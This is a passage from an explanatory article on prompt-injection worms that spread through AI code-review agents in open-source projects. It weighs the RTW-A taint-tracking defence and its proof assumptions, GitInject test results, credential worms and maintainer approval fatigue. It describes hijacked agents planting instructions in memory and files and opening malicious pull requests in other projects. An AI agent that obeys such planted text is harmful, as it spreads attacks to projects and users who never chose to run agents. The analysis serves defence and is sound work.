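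Files that agents load at the start of a session need extra protection, because an agent is certain to read anything written to them. RTW-A prevents agents from editing their core instruction files, so changes must come through a trusted route such as a signed update from an administrator. New notes for an agent's long-term memory first go into a separate store, and a program admits only those with an approved format, source, scope, level of authority and lifetime. An instruction to add a false licence notice to every file would fail the format check.

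### What the theorem guarantees

Zha and Wang prove that, under these rules, attacker-controlled text cannot complete the sequence of a tainted write, a later read and a high-risk action through any chain of agents or carriers. The software blocks the read if the text comes back through a file. An agent may read text that arrives from outside for the first time, but then loses the powers needed to spread it.

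The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The software checks every read that reaches a model and every high-risk action, and nothing can bypass it.
- Labels stay with a file between sessions, even if someone renames it.
- The system can distinguish files that someone has verified as clean from files that came from outside.
- Everything that a contaminated model writes receives a label, and only something outside the model can remove it.

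If these assumptions hold, the guarantee applies however easily an attack can fool the model. This is a major advantage over training, which only makes attacks less likely to succeed. But the theorem follows fairly directly from the rules, because software that always refuses the last step of an attack never lets the attack finish. Building software that satisfies the assumptions is the difficult part.

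Tracking tainted text would be particularly hard for open-source projects. Git doesn't record whether text is tainted, so a project would need another way to keep the label attached as people merge, fork and copy files. It would also have to decide when to trust a stranger's contribution. If merging removed the label, a maintainer who merged without reading could mark a payload as trusted, but if the label stayed, much of a typical project's code would remain tainted indefinitely.

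The rules would also restrict ordinary reviews. A public comment probably counts as a high-risk action because other agents can read it, so a review agent, which has to read strangers' pull requests, would need a person's approval to post its review. The agent could instead choose from a few fixed verdicts that a program could check, but maintainers would lose the explanation that makes a review useful. The verdict could also be wrong, because the theorem covers how attacks spread, not whether an agent's conclusions are correct.

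Zha and Wang tested RTW-A on only one of their three agent frameworks. They report that it blocked every attack chain they had demonstrated while ordinary work continued, but they don't give the number of trials and have not yet released figures for how much it slows the agent down. The result shows that the defence can be built for a personal agent, but nobody has reported testing it on pull requests.

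### Protecting other projects

RTW-A protects a chain of projects only if every project in it uses the defence, because an infected project's agent can still send a malicious pull request to one that doesn't. Maintainers can reduce this risk by limiting the agent's credentials to one repository, so that a hijacked agent has no account it can use to contribute elsewhere.

Cross suggests requiring human approval when an agent wants to send many messages or overwrite shared repositories. A worm that opens pull requests in dozens of projects would trigger this rule, but one that opens a single pull request each time might not. A project that needs its agent to contribute to other projects could require approval for every outgoing pull request, which would interrupt maintainers much less often than approving every incoming one.

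Credential worms can avoid all the controls on the agent because they use stolen tokens directly. Projects depend instead on short-lived tokens, branch protection and the hosting site's ability to disable infected repositories, as GitHub did with Microsoft's.

### Should projects use review agents?

Lemmer-Webber advises against review agents partly because she expects a worm to first attack the projects that use them. She also warns that it would then spread to people who use no agents. This is a further objection, because a maintainer who adds a review agent takes a risk on behalf of everyone who uses the project, most of whom will never know about the decision.

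GitInject's results give her advice some support. The only two configurations that stopped all nine attacks did so by refusing to review outsiders' work, which amounts to having no review agent for those contributors.

Isbarov and colleagues are more permissive. They recommend specific protections for projects that want automatic review of outside contributions. To deal with the remaining risk, they suggest either having a human review the changes the agent has approved or limiting the agent to giving advice. OpenAI's comparison with a support worker leads to a similar conclusion, that the agent will make mistakes but a project can still use it if those mistakes have limited consequences.

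The practical case for using review agents is that maintainers have too little time and miss things themselves. Claude found the subtle flaw in the Flask change when no malicious file interfered, and the review agent that hackerbot-claw attacked warned the maintainers. A project that avoids agents can still get a credential worm through an ordinary package.

Both approval steps, for maintainers and for developers, depend on people who may be tired. If the leap-year library receives 40 outside pull requests a week, and a maintainer spends five minutes checking the raw text and changed files of each before letting the agent run, the checks take more than three hours a week, not counting code review. The maintainer may soon start approving runs without looking, just as many developers accept a request to trust a folder without reading it. The approval step would then provide little protection,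 although the project might still count on it.

Fatigue is also a reason to use an agent, because the same maintainer reviewing all 40 changes alone may let ordinary malicious code through. The agent helps if it gives the maintainer more time for risky changes, such as edits to workflows, instruction files and dependencies, but it increases the risk if the maintainer reads its summary instead of the code.

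The disagreement is therefore partly about whether maintainers who use an agent catch more harmful changes than those who don't, once attackers start targeting the agent. GitInject tested agents on their own, so its results don't settle this. A small project that receives a few pull requests a month loses little by following Lemmer-Webber's advice. A busy project has more reason to use an agent, provided the agent holds no lasting credentials and can't change code. Its maintainers can find the agent's warnings useful, but they should give its approval very little weight, because most attackers would want a favourable review.
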